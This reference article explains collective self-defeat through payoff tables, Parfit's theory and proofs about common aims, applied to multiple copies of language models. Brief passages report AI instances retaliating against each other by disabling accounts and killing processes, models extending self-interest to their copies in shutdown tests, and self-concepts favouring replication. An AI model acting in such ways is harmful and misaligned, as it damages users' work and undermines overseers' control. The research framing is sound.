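# Collective self-defeat among agents or copies that share an objective

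## Shared objectives, copies and the games used to describe them

Collective self-defeat occurs when several agents each do what seems best by some goal, and the goal is achieved less well than it could have been. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named the strictest form, calling a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" when its aims are worse achieved if everyone successfully follows it than if no one does. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game that mathematicians began to study around 1950. AI has added a new kind of case, since a developer can start many copies of one model and give them all the same goal, and the copies can still get in each other's way.

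Suppose a developer starts two instances, or copies, of one language model (two separate running processes) and tells both to finish a small program that still lacks a parser and a set of tests. Neither instance can see what the other is doing. Both begin with the parser, which the developer listed first, and the program ends up with two parsers and no tests. Starting with the parser was a sensible choice for either instance, and would have been the right one if the other had started on the tests.

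In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five instances of one model a list of twenty small programming tasks and let them divide the work themselves. In the first round of one run, all three instances of Google's Gemini 3 Flash claimed task 1, although every version of the list had at least four other tasks open at the start. Teams that divided their own work had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams whose tasks the researchers had assigned beforehand. The median speed of the teams that divided their own work was 0.88 times that of a single instance working alone.

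In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes running sixteen instances of the company's model Claude on one project. The team did well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to divide up. Then it had to compile the Linux kernel, a single large task. Every instance hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so the extra fifteen instances added nothing. This pattern is common enough that *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents that work together, lists it as a type of failure called "work overlap".

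### Payoff tables

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its simplest form, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff, or utility, for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is by whatever standard the player applies, which may have nothing to do with money or the player's own welfare.

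For the two instances above, the natural choice of number is the count of finished subtasks. Each cell lists the first instance's number and then the second's.

| | Second writes parser | Second writes tests |
|---|---|---|
| First writes parser | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| First writes tests | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The two numbers in each cell are equal, which makes this a common-payoff game. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), a standard textbook, defines this as a game in which, for every combination of actions, all players receive the same payoff. The players have no conflicting interests, so they only need to coordinate.

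The prisoner's dilemma has a different structure. Each player can cooperate or defect, and the payoffs are these:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Any four payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma if the lone defector gets the most, mutual cooperation comes next, mutual defection third, and the lone cooperator gets the least. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give an example from computer networks. Two users share a connection, and each can run software that slows down when the line is congested or software that does not. If both run software that slows down, each has a delay of 1 millisecond. If neither does, each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If only one does, that user has a delay of 4 milliseconds and the other has none.

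The players in a prisoner's dilemma need not be selfish, although the story that gave the game its name, in which two arrested accomplices must each decide whether to confess, makes them look that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that people who rationally pursue goals of any kind, each on their own, may all have less success than if they had not. The game does require the two players to rank the outcomes differently. In the table above, the first player's favourite cell is the second player's least favourite.

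### Dominance, best response and equilibrium

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, a player gets a payoff of 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other player defects, the payoffs are 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists call it strictly dominant. If both players reason this way, they both defect and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

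The subtask game has no dominant action, because writing the tests is better if the other instance writes the parser and worse if it does not. A player's best response is the action that gives that player the best result given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others', so no player would gain by changing only their own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. The subtask game has two equilibria in which each instance picks a definite task. In one, the first instance writes the parser and the second writes the tests, and in the other they swap tasks.

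An equilibrium can be a bad outcome, as in mutual defection. The outcome with two parsers is not an equilibrium, because either instance could raise the count from 1 to 2 if it alone switched. The two instances missed both good equilibria because each had to choose before seeing the other's choice.

A player in that position has to work with probabilities. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, with each payoff weighted by its probability. Let q be the probability that the other instance writes the parser. Then:

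- writing the parser finishes q × 1 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − q subtasks on average;
- writing the tests finishes q × 2 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 + q.

The parser is the better choice whenever q is below one half. An instance that expects its partner to write the tests is therefore right to write the parser. If both instances expect this, both write the parser and both expectations turn out to be wrong, even though neither instance made a mistake in reasoning about the goal.

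The same calculation gives a different result for the prisoner's dilemma. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating yields 3q on average and defecting yields 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive for every q. No belief about the other player makes cooperation the better choice, provided that q does not depend on one's own action. That assumption is reasonable for strangers but open to question for two copies of one program, because whatever leads one copy to cooperate may well lead the other to do so too.

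So far each player has used a pure strategy, which picks one action for certain. A mixed strategy picks an action at random, with a set probability for each. If both instances toss a fair coin between the parser and the tests, q is one half and either action finishes 1.5 subtasks on average. Neither instance can improve this by changing its own strategy alone, so this is a third Nash equilibrium. It is worse than the other two, which finish 2, but it lets both players follow the same rule. That matters when identical copies have to act differently and nothing determines which copy should do what.

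### What two instances have in common

Two instances of one model share their weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to text. They often share a prompt as well. Carlini's sixteen instances all ran from the same prompt file, and each session began in a fresh software environment with no memory of earlier sessions.

Copies of a language model do not share a context, which is the text an instance works from: its instructions, what it has read, and its own earlier replies. Two contexts can start out identical and diverge within minutes, partly because of random sampling. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then draws one, so two instances with the same context can continue differently. Each draw then becomes part of the context for the next. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*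 reports that agents vary from run to run even with identical prompts.

Instances also differ in their position in the task. They have different names, such as "Dev1" and "Dev3", and one may hold a file that another is waiting for. In the experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, every instance received an up-to-date list of tasks and owners before each round, but then all instances replied simultaneously. In the first round the list showed no owners, and no instance could see the others' claims before making its own.

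How much these differences change the way copies behave depends on the setting. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a run in which thirty agents on the same model came online together to build a game, and eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". That is remarkable agreement given that they could have chosen any name, but the other twelve agents did not choose it.

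### Same code, same objective, same choice

Discussions of copies often conflate three claims. "Same code" means two instances run on the same weights. "Same objective" means they rank all outcomes the same way, so their payoff table needs only one number per cell. "Same choice" means they take the same action. None of these guarantees either of the others.

Instances that run the same code can have different objectives, because much of what an instance pursues comes from its prompt. In another of Anthropic's 2026 experiments, three instances of one model were each told to port the same software to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They mistook one another for saboteurs and retaliated, disabling accounts and writing scripts that killed rival processes. In 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, the instances reached a truce, while in most runs with two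 older models the conflict ended by force or did not end. Even instances given the same prompt can have different objectives if it states the goal with a word such as "my", which refers to something different in each copy.

Agents can share an objective without running the same code. Two self-driving cars from different makers that meet on a narrow road both need above all to avoid a collision. Making the same choice also doesn't show that agents share an objective. When both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, each would have preferred that the other cooperate.

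It is harder to say whether two instances with the same code and the same objective will make the same choice. The three Gemini instances all claimed task 1 when they needed to choose different tasks. The task was to write a function that formats numbers, and they needed to agree on rounding, but one announced that it would round to two decimal places and another to three. In a more successful trial, Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt to look for security flaws in open-source software and a forum where they could talk. Over time the agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw.

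Even when copies agree, their shared code may not be the reason, since any two competent agents tend to get the same hard questions wrong. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tries to separate the two causes by counting how often three copies of a model all misjudged the same teammate in the cooperative card game Hanabi. A statistical model that accounts only for how hard each teammate was to read and for the language model's overall accuracy already predicts such joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate for independent observers. Most of the association therefore comes from the difficulty of the question. The rest is specific to the language model and grows with its accuracy. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 erred together 1.66 times as often as difficulty and accuracy would predict, while copies of two smaller models showed no excess. It seems safest to treat the choices of copies as strongly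 correlated but not certain to agree.

### Miscoordination and conflict

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit in a course on cooperation among AI systems, sorts interactions by how far the agents' objectives agree. Some are fully cooperative, like the subtask game, and some are fully competitive. Mixed-motive settings, such as the prisoner's dilemma, fall in between because the agents' interests partly overlap. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use this division in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* to distinguish two kinds of cooperation failure: miscoordination, among agents with the same objective, and conflict, among agents whose objectives differ. Conflict in this sense covers much more than open hostility.

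Two agents share an objective, in the strict sense used here, only if they want the same outcome. Teammates who win a prize together or not at all meet this standard, but two agents that each want a prize only one can win merely have symmetrical goals. Hammond and colleagues note that people rarely meet the standard, since even players on the same side care who scores. AI systems can meet it more easily, most likely when a single person or company sets several agents to work on one task.

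When agents share an objective, there is one best result, and miscoordination is how far they fall short of it. If both write parsers and neither writes tests, they score 1 where 2 was possible. In a mixed-motive setting, the players may disagree about which result is best, so Hammond and colleagues count as conflict any outcome that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. Mutual defection qualifies because mutual cooperation is better for both players. The definition can exclude cases where one player exploits another, such as when a defector gets 5 and a cooperator gets 0, because every alternative would leave the defector worse off.

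Communication also affects the two failures differently. When agents have the same preferences, one can announce what it will do and the others can plan around it, and none has a reason to lie or deviate. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection remains the dominant strategy even if the players talk first. Repeating the game can make cooperation rational but does not guarantee it. When Anthropic had copies play the game repeatedly and allowed them to communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their own rewards.

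For that reason, Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, whereas conflict could grow worse. Later evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's game-building trials, teams of older models failed to get most of their proposed code changes merged, often because the changes clashed. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got far more of theirs merged, largely by keeping each agent to its own files. Of the five models in the trials, only Sonnet 5 got a high proportion of its changes merged while also doing much of its work on shared code.

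## Parfit's definition and why a common aim seems safe

Moral philosophers reached a similar distinction between conflict and miscoordination by asking whether a theory about how to act can work against its own aims. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, Parfit (1979) proposed that a moral theory defeats itself if its believers think they ought to act in ways that set back their own moral aims. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he extended the question to theories of rational choice and distinguished four ways a theory can defeat itself.

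Parfit describes each theory by the aims it gives people. The self-interest theory gives each person the aim that their own life go as well as possible. Consequentialism gives everyone the aim that outcomes be as good as possible. Common-sense morality, his name for what most people believe, includes special duties to one's own children, friends, patients, clients and fellow citizens. He uses "aim" broadly, so a moral ban on an act gives each person the aim of never doing it.

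### Four kinds of self-defeat

Self-defeat is indirect when the damage comes from trying to achieve an aim, or from being the sort of person who always tries. It is direct when the damage comes from succeeding in doing whichever available act best serves the aim. Both kinds can be individual, where one person sets back their own aims, or collective, where several people together set back theirs.

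Parfit illustrates indirect individual self-defeat with a driver whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other motorist around would take him home for a large reward, payable on arrival. The stranded driver never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly. Once home, he would gain nothing by paying, and both of them know this. The motorist therefore doesn't believe his promise to pay, and the driver spends the night in the desert. He never did anything that was worse for him than the alternatives, but he would have been better off if he had been trustworthy.

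Parfit thinks consequentialism is probably indirectly and collectively self-defeating. His example is a world in which everyone is a "pure do-gooder", always disposed to do whatever makes the outcome best. Much of people's happiness comes from love for particular people and the desire to work well, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on such desires. They would also deceive themselves, since someone who wants another person dead can easily come to believe that the death would be for the best. The example shows that people who share an aim can still do badly by pursuing it, but in Parfit's view it does not refute consequentialism, because a consequentialist can conclude that people should cultivate other motives.

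Direct individual self-defeat requires aims that change over time. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, adapts a case from the philosopher Brian Hedden about a Russian nobleman who is a fervent left-winger at 20 and knows he will be an equally fervent right-winger by middle age. At 20 he can sign a binding contract to give $50,000 of a later inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. The two gifts would cancel out, and at both ages he would rather give nothing than give to both sides. But whatever he does at the other age, signing best serves his aims at 20, and giving to the right best serves his aims at 60. If he always acts on his present aims, he gives away $100,000 with no net effect.

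Parfit argues that the self-interest theory cannot fail in this way because it gives a person the same aim at every age. If a series of acts makes someone's life go as well as possible, each act in the series was the best one available at the time. His defence of consequentialism has the same form, with different people in place of different ages.

### Defining direct collective self-defeat

The definition of direct collective self-defeat depends on what it means to follow a theory successfully. For Parfit, a person does this when they do whichever available act best achieves the aims the theory gives them. He judges success by results, so effort and good reasoning are not enough, and he judges each person separately, taking what everyone else does as given. In game theory terms, each person who succeeds has made a best response to the others' actual choices. If everyone succeeds, the group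 is therefore at a Nash equilibrium, where the payoffs measure how well each person's aims are achieved.

Parfit first considered a simple definition, under which a theory is directly collectively self-defeating if a group achieves its aims less well when all its members successfully follow the theory than when none do. He rejected this definition because of cases like the following, in which two people share one aim and each must choose among three actions. The numbers used here replace his rankings.

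| | Second does 1 | Second does 2 | Second does 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First does 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| First does 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| First does 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If both do 1, the outcome is worth 2. Each has successfully followed the common aim, because switching alone would have lowered the value to 0. If both do 2, the outcome is worth 3, but neither has successfully followed the aim, because either could have raised the value to 4 by switching alone to 3. The outcome is therefore better when neither succeeds than when both do, so consequentialism defeats itself by the simple definition.

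Parfit thought this verdict was unjustified. If one person had done 2 and the other 3, both would also have successfully followed the aim, and they would have reached one of the best outcomes. Consequentialism fails to lead them to those outcomes, but it does not lead them away, and Parfit calls it indeterminate in such cases. He credits the point to the philosopher Donald Regan.

Parfit's final definition adds the word "certain". A theory is directly collectively self-defeating when, if all members of a group successfully follow it, they are certain to leave each member's aims worse achieved than "if none of us had". He adds a second test for theories that give everyone the same aims. Such a theory also defeats itself if people can achieve those aims best only by not successfully following it.

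The "none of us" clause sets a demanding standard by comparing only two extremes, everyone following the theory and no one following it. Parfit chose these because they are the simplest cases and are enough for his argument. The loss must also fall on every member of the group. If everyone follows the theory successfully and most people end up worse off but a few better off, the theory may be bad, but it is not self-defeating in this sense. "Us" can be any group of two or more people.

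### The parents' case

A theory can meet this definition when it gives different people different aims, how well each person's aim is achieved depends partly on what others do, and no one's choice affects what the others choose. The self-interest theory meets all three conditions in the prisoner's dilemma. In Parfit's version, each prisoner saves himself two years by confessing, whatever the other does, but each gets ten years if both confess and only two if both stay silent.

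Unselfish people can face the same dilemma. In Parfit's example, two parents cannot communicate, and each can either save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a different and somewhat greater harm. Each child faces both harms. Parfit gives no numbers, but suppose the lesser harm is two days of illness and the greater is three. The table gives the days of illness for the first parent's child and then for the second's.

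| | Second saves own child | Second saves the other's child |
|---|---|---|
| First saves own child | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First saves the other's child | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each parent can spare their own child two days of illness by saving that child, whatever the other parent does. But if both do what common-sense morality asks of a parent, each child is ill for three days instead of the two they would have been ill if both parents had gone against it.

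Parfit shows that the problem remains even if a parent's real aim is to look after their child personally, which no one else can do for them. He agrees that some benefits should come from a child's own parents. But in another version of the case, each parent can either give their own child some benefit or enable the other parent to give the other child a greater benefit. Each can do more for their own child by choosing the first option, yet both could do more for their children if both chose the second.

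In the most extreme version, each parent has four children in mortal danger and can save either one of their own or three of the other's. Two children live if both parents save their own, and six live if both save the other's. Parfit does not think loving parents could bring themselves to save the other's children instead of their own, or that it would be better on the whole if they could. Cases involving many people are more common. He describes poor fishermen who can each feed their children slightly better by fishing without limit, but because they all do this, all their children are much worse fed.

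All these cases depend on the agents having different aims. Copies of an AI system can also have different aims if their shared prompt states a goal with the word "my".

### Parfit's revision and an objection

Parfit does not conclude that the self-interest theory is false, because it is a theory about what is rational for an individual, and each prisoner does better by confessing than by staying silent. Fullhart adds that one can consistently hold both that each prisoner ought to confess and that the two ought to stay silent rather than both confess. Each prisoner chooses between his own two acts, taking the other's choice as given, while the judgment about the pair compares joint outcomes that neither can bring about alone.

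Parfit thinks morality has to meet a higher standard because it answers the question of how we should all act. He therefore proposes that where common-sense morality is self-defeating, everyone should ideally do what would better achieve each person's moral aims. Each parent should save the other's child, and all the fishermen should limit their catch.

The revision also needs a rule for cases where some people will not cooperate. Suppose ten fishermen share a stock. Each one who limits his catch brings home 3 fewer units of food for his children, but lets the stock recover enough to give every family, including his own, 1 extra unit. If m fishermen limit their catch, each of their families ends up with m − 3 units more than if no one had, and every other family ends up with m more. The cooperators' families break even when three fishermen take part and gain 1 unit each when four do, so four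 is the smallest number at which the scheme benefits the cooperators' own children. Parfit calls this number k and says each person ought to cooperate if they believe at least k people will. He says "ought" because cooperating still leaves each man's children 2 units worse off than if he left it to the others.

Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-relative consequentialism and collective self-defeat*, considers the objection that this revision is ad hoc, since it changes the theory in exactly the cases where the theory gets into trouble. He had not seen the objection in print, but he gives three answers. First, common-sense morality already contains many complicated principles, so adding another to meet a serious problem is legitimate. Second, the revision corrects a more general mistake that Parfit had identified, which is to judge each act only by its own effects. If two people shoot a man at the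 same moment and either shot alone would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but together they killed him. Hammerton acknowledges that philosophers dispute this diagnosis. Third, several critics think common-sense morality already contains what Parfit wants to add, in which case there is no ad hoc addition to defend.

The third answer has the most support. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, reports Arthur Kuflik's argument that ordinary morality already condemns a fisherman who fishes freely while enough others hold back, because he is making his children free riders. Parfit later accepted this argument. Adams adds that Parfit's revision applies only where everyone's children, clients or friends would do better, and he suspects that most conflicts between loyalty and impartiality do not meet that condition. Parfit may therefore have overstated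 how much ordinary morality needs to change. This dispute does not affect Parfit's account of how the dilemmas arise, which requires only that people with different aims each act on their own.

### The argument that a common aim is safe

Consequentialism gives everyone the same aim, and Parfit argues that this protects it from direct collective self-defeat. If a group's acts together produce the best possible outcome, no member could have made the outcome better by acting differently, so every member has successfully followed consequentialism. The group therefore never has to disobey the theory to reach the best outcome. It also can't be certain that the group does worse when everyone follows the theory successfully than when no one does, because one way for everyone to follow it successfully is to produce the best outcome.

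The argument only requires a standard of goodness that ranks outcomes in the same order for everyone. Parfit allows that this standard might combine happiness with fairness, honesty and respect for rights.

People who share a theory can still have different aims if the theory ranks outcomes differently for different people. Some philosophers defend an "agent-relative" consequentialism, on which everyone should bring about the best outcome but "best" depends on who is acting. For example, a killing that I commit may be worse relative to me than several killings by others. Hammerton discusses a case that Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau raised against this view. Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless someone intervenes. Each has one dose of a drug that prevents one killing if they take it themselves and two if they give it to the other. If each wants above all to minimise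 their own killings, each will take the drug, whatever the other does, and each will kill two children. If they had treated each other, each would have killed only one. They would have done so if both had wanted to minimise the total number of killings, since treating the other saves two lives rather than one.

Unselfish aims can also fail if agents do not share them. In a note, Parfit describes two pure altruists, each of whom can give himself a benefit or give the other a smaller one. Suppose the benefits are worth 3 and 2. Because each altruist cares only about the other's welfare, each gives the other 2, and both end up with 2. If both had kept the larger benefit, each would have had 3, and each would have better achieved his aim for the other.

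### Two proofs

In a common-payoff game, Parfit's argument becomes a short proof. Suppose there are finitely many agents, each with finitely many actions, and let u be the payoff they all receive.

The best outcome is always a Nash equilibrium. There are only finitely many outcomes, so at least one, b, has the highest payoff. No outcome has a payoff above u(b), so no agent can gain by changing only their own action from b, which makes b an equilibrium.

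This also shows that no group of agents could do better than b by changing their actions together. The same is true if they choose randomly, because an average of payoffs no higher than u(b) cannot exceed u(b). The proof does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma because no single outcome there is best for both players.

A second result is that if every agent has a dominant action, the outcome in which all of them take it is at least as good as any other. The proof doesn't require strict dominance, only that the action never does worse than the agent's other actions, whatever the other agents do.

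To prove this, call the dominant actions d1, d2 and so on up to dn, and start from any outcome (a1, a2, …, an). Switch the first agent from a1 to d1 and leave everyone else alone. The payoff does not fall, because d1 never does worse than a1. Then switch the second agent to d2. Again the payoff does not fall, because d2 never does worse than a2, whatever the others are doing. Continuing in this way gives a chain:

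u(a1, a2, …, an) ≤ u(d1, a2, …, an) ≤ … ≤ u(d1, d2, …, dn)

The chain can start from any outcome, so no outcome is better than the one where it ends. If the dominant actions are strictly dominant, each change of action raises the payoff, so the final outcome is better than every other.

The proof works because u is the same number for everyone at every step. In the 5-3-1-0 prisoner's dilemma, where each player has a separate payoff, the chain starts at mutual cooperation with 3 each. When the first player switches to defecting, their payoff rises from 3 to 5 and the second player's falls from 3 to 0. When the second player also switches, their payoff rises from 0 to 1 and the first player's falls from 5 to 1. Each switch helps the player who makes it, but after both switches each player has lost 2.

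### The prisoner's dilemma with a common aim

Suppose the two players in this dilemma now care only about the sum of their payoffs. The available actions are the same, but each outcome has the same value for both players.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 6 | 5 |
| First defects | 5 | 2 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives a sum of 6 and defecting gives 5. If the other player defects, cooperating gives 5 and defecting gives 2. Cooperation is now strictly dominant, so mutual cooperation, which has the highest sum, is also an equilibrium, as the first proof requires.

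The parents' case changes in the same way. If both parents want to minimise the total days of illness, the total is six when both save their own child, five when only one does, and four when each saves the other's. Each parent should save the other's child, whatever the other parent does, because that prevents three days of illness rather than two.

A common aim always removes the prisoner's dilemma, but it makes cooperation dominant only for some payoffs. When both players aim to maximize the sum of their payoffs, cooperation is strictly dominant only if the total is higher when both cooperate than when only one defects, and higher when only one defects than when both defect. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 meet both conditions.

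A common aim does not resolve every prisoner's dilemma. If the lone defector gets 7 instead of 5, the totals are 6 for mutual cooperation, 7 when only one player defects and 2 for mutual defection. The highest total now requires exactly one player to defect, and the common aim does not determine which one.

In a dilemma with payoffs of 5 for the lone defector, 4 each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection and 0 for the lone cooperator, the totals look like this:

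| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 8 | 5 |
| First defects | 5 | 6 |

Each player does best by matching the other's action. Neither action is dominant, so the second proof does not apply. The first proof still applies, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but mutual defection is one too.

### What the proofs leave open

Parfit's final definition does not count this last game as self-defeat, because the players can successfully follow their aim and get 8. Fullhart uses a broader term that does cover the game, so by his standard a common aim is not safe. He calls a theory "possibly directly self-defeating" if people can successfully follow it and still achieve its aims less well than if they had acted differently.

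Parfit recognised the gap and proposed a partial remedy. He argued that a person who has done the best act available, given what others did, may still not have done what they ought. They should also have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have done better together, and if so, they ought to have persuaded the group to act that way if they could. In the last game, a player who could talk to the other beforehand should have argued for mutual cooperation. Parfit admits that some coordination problems need more complicated rules. Persuasion also does not help agents who must choose before they can communicate.

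The proofs also don't rule out agents failing at a common aim because they misjudge one another. The two instances that both wrote a parser did not successfully follow their goal in Parfit's sense, since either would have finished more of the program by writing the tests instead. Their failure is closer to his indirect self-defeat, in which people try to achieve an aim and do badly. By contrast, the two players who both defect in the last game have each made the best choice given what the other did, yet they get 6 when they could have had 8.

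## Copies whose goals only look the same

A common goal protects a group from the prisoner's dilemma only if its members really share it. Two copies can run the same code, with the goal stated in the same words, and still want different things. Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*, gives the example of a program whose goal is to gain resources. Skalse defines a utility function as one that assigns a number to every possible state of the world, and an agent optimises it by pushing the world towards states with higher numbers. If two copies of the program share an environment, copy A pushes towards a world in which A holds the resources, and copy B towards one in which B does. By this definition, they have different utility functions even though their code is identical.

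Robert Miles, in a comment on Skalse's post, traced the difference to the word "I". An instruction to maximise the resources that I control does not assign numbers to states of the world until someone specifies who "I" is. The code contains a function U(i, s), where s is a state of the world and i is whichever agent is running the code. Copy A maximises U(A, s) and copy B maximises U(B, s). This kind of goal is indexical, unlike the total U(A, s) + U(B, s), which has the same value whichever copy calculates it.

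This can happen even if the code contains no word like "my". Another commenter, Linda Linsefors, pointed out that if a program learns by pursuing a reward signal, two copies of it will each pursue their own signal, and the two signals are physically separate.

Identical agents in different places may have the same utility function and simply take different actions, as a commenter called philh replied to Chris van Merwijk. Van Merwijk had suggested that being in different places is enough to give identical agents different utility functions, and that this is probably true of almost all agents, which seems too strong. Two copies that want as many trees on Earth as possible will plant them in different places, but they would make the same choice between two finished worlds. Parfit's two parents would choose differently, because "my child" refers to a different child for each of them.

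### My reward and the total

Suppose two instances are writing separate modules of one program, and each has an hour left. Each can spend it on its own module, which will then pass 2 more tests, or on documenting that module for the other instance, whose module will then pass 3 more. The table gives the extra tests passed by the first instance's module, then by the second's.

| | Second helps | Second works alone |
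|---|---|---|
| First helps | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First works alone | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the prompt tells each instance to maximise the tests passed by "my module", the instances face a prisoner's dilemma, and each module gains 2 tests instead of 3.

If the prompt instead tells each instance to maximise the total, both help, because helping gives up 2 tests to gain 3.

More generally, suppose an act reduces the reward of the copy that performs it by c units and raises the combined reward of the other copies by b units. Copies that maximise their own reward will refuse whenever c is above zero, while copies that maximise the total will perform the act whenever b is greater than c. The two goals lead to different choices, and a prisoner's dilemma arises, when b is greater than c and c is greater than zero.

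Training may well put copies in that range. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* predicts that developers who train several instances on a shared codebase will reward each one for its own subtask, because a score for the whole project is a noisier signal of which actions were good. An instance that helps with another's subtask would then lose reward.

### Changing the goal before knowing which copy one is

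The commenter cousin_it replied to Skalse that only agents that "aren't very smart" would stay in this position. A very smart agent would rewrite its goal as soon as it started up, before it had observed anything. It would adopt a weighted sum of its copies' selfish goals, weighting each by the probability it assigned to being that copy. With two equally likely copies, the new goal is ½U(A, s) + ½U(B, s). This is half the total, so it ranks outcomes as the total does, and both copies in the example above would help.

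A selfish agent has a reason to make this change, because the weighted sum is its own expected reward while it does not know which copy it is. That reward is 3 tests if both copies help and 2 if neither does.

The weights need not be equal. Let p be the probability of being copy A. When A helps, A's module loses 2 tests and B's gains 3, so the weighted sum changes by 3(1 − p) − 2p, or 3 − 5p. When B helps, it changes by 5p − 2. Both changes are positive if p is between 0.4 and 0.6. If p is 0.7, the sum is highest when B helps and A does not, which leaves A's module with 5 tests and B's with none. Even then the copies have no conflict, because B has adopted a goal that ranks this outcome highest.

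The timing is essential because an agent that has already learned it is copy B, and still has its original goal, would be giving something up for a stranger's benefit. Skalse also thought the reply applied too broadly. Any agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate if conflict would leave them worse off than enforcing cooperation, so the same argument would suggest that very intelligent agents with different utility functions are rare in general. In response, cousin_it said that identical programs are a special case, because they reason identically until they observe something, which makes agreement between them much simpler than a bargain between programs with different code.

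Van Merwijk raised three practical objections. An agent might be unable to change its own code without first observing something, for example because it needs an external device. It might not know that it has copies. And for many designs, a new goal would require a major change in architecture, much as two human sociopaths could not adopt the average of their goals without rebuilding their brains. cousin_it replied that the argument was mostly about idealised agents.

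All three objections apply to language models. An instance may read its name, its role and its user's request in the first text it receives, which leaves it no earlier moment to choose a goal. But a developer can write the prompt before any copy starts, and can state the goal in terms of the total.

### How far "my" reaches

Copies with an indexical goal can still share an objective, because "my" can refer to something they have in common. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI can coherently identify as an instance, a model or a persona, and that different models tend to choose differently. If copies take "my reward" to mean the reward of every instance with their weights, they are all maximising the same quantity.

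*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, notes that if an agent's goals are indexical, meaning that they refer to the agent itself, its copies are separate agents whose success or failure does not matter to it. The paper doubts that all models are like this. It cites tests in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 that a computer held the only copy of it, and takes the results to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies.

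Copies with the same weights may not share an objective. In a debate protocol, for example, two AI debaters argue before an AI judge. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* points out that all three may come from the same weights, but the judge and the debaters have different training incentives.

Training could narrow or broaden a model's idea of itself. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* considers models that want reward for its own sake. Some might care only about reward in the current episode, a single run of a training task, while others might care about the reward of all instances with the same weights. The post suggests that models may start with the broad view because the texts they learn from refer to an AI in the singular, by its model name. Training episodes that affect one another would then favour the narrow view, since a model that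 gives up its own reward for another instance scores worse. For near-future models of this type, the post gives the narrow view a 55% chance and the broad view 45%.

Meinke, replying to similar arguments, accepts that training several agents together could favour indexical goals, but thinks that training agents to delegate parts of a task to instances of themselves has the opposite effect, because it gives them an incentive to identify with those instances. Meinke expects current training to include substantially more of such delegation than of competition between agents.

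A model's idea of itself also seems easy to change. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compares variants of a model with different views of what they are. Variants that identified with something that can exist in many places at once, such as their weights, treated any single instance as dispensable and favoured having more instances. They had no goal about replication, and this preference was a side effect of what they had learned about themselves. If self-descriptions can change preferences in this way, the same prompt containing the word "my" could give copies of one model a shared objective and copies of another model separate objectives.

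### Almost the same objective

Small differences between agents' objectives can do large harm. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example. Two AI agents each provide one part of a service and choose its quality, a whole number from 0 to 7. The quality of the whole service is the lower of the two numbers. People and the agents all want this quality to be as high as possible, but each agent also gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower number. If they choose the same number, each gets a bonus of 2.

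If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. If one agent lowers its part to 6, the overall quality falls by 1, but that agent's bonus rises from 2 to 4, so it gets 10. The other agent gets only 6 and now does best to choose 5, one below its partner. The next table continues this process, with one agent at a time making its best response to the other's last choice.

| | First chooses | Second chooses | Overall quality | First gets | Second gets |
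|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| First lowers its part | 6 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Second lowers its part | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| First lowers its part | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Second lowers its part | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| First lowers its part | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Second lowers its part | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| First lowers its part | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Second lowers its part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

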